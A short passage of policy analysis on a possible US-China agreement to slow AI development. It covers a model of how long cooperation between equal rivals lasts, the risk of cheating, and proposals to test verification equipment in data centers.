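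Astral Codex Ten expects less resistance from China, because Plan A would let it catch up, and a country that is losing the race should welcome an enforced tie. But the United States would be giving up its lead, and a tie is also harder to police. If the two countries have equal models and computing power, a cheater is ahead from the first day. In Gan's model, cooperation between equals lasts until month 12.4 if a country needs a 12-month head start to win decisively, and can't begin at all if a six-month head start is enough.

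The terms that China would most easily accept are therefore the ones that leave each country the least time to catch the other cheating. Cheaper monitoring would ease this problem more than almost anything else. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin with a rival that was six months behind and had as many chips as the United States. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the new dialogue with China to prepare ways to verify limits on AI. The two governments could start by testing monitoring equipment in one data center each, before either had agreed to slow down.
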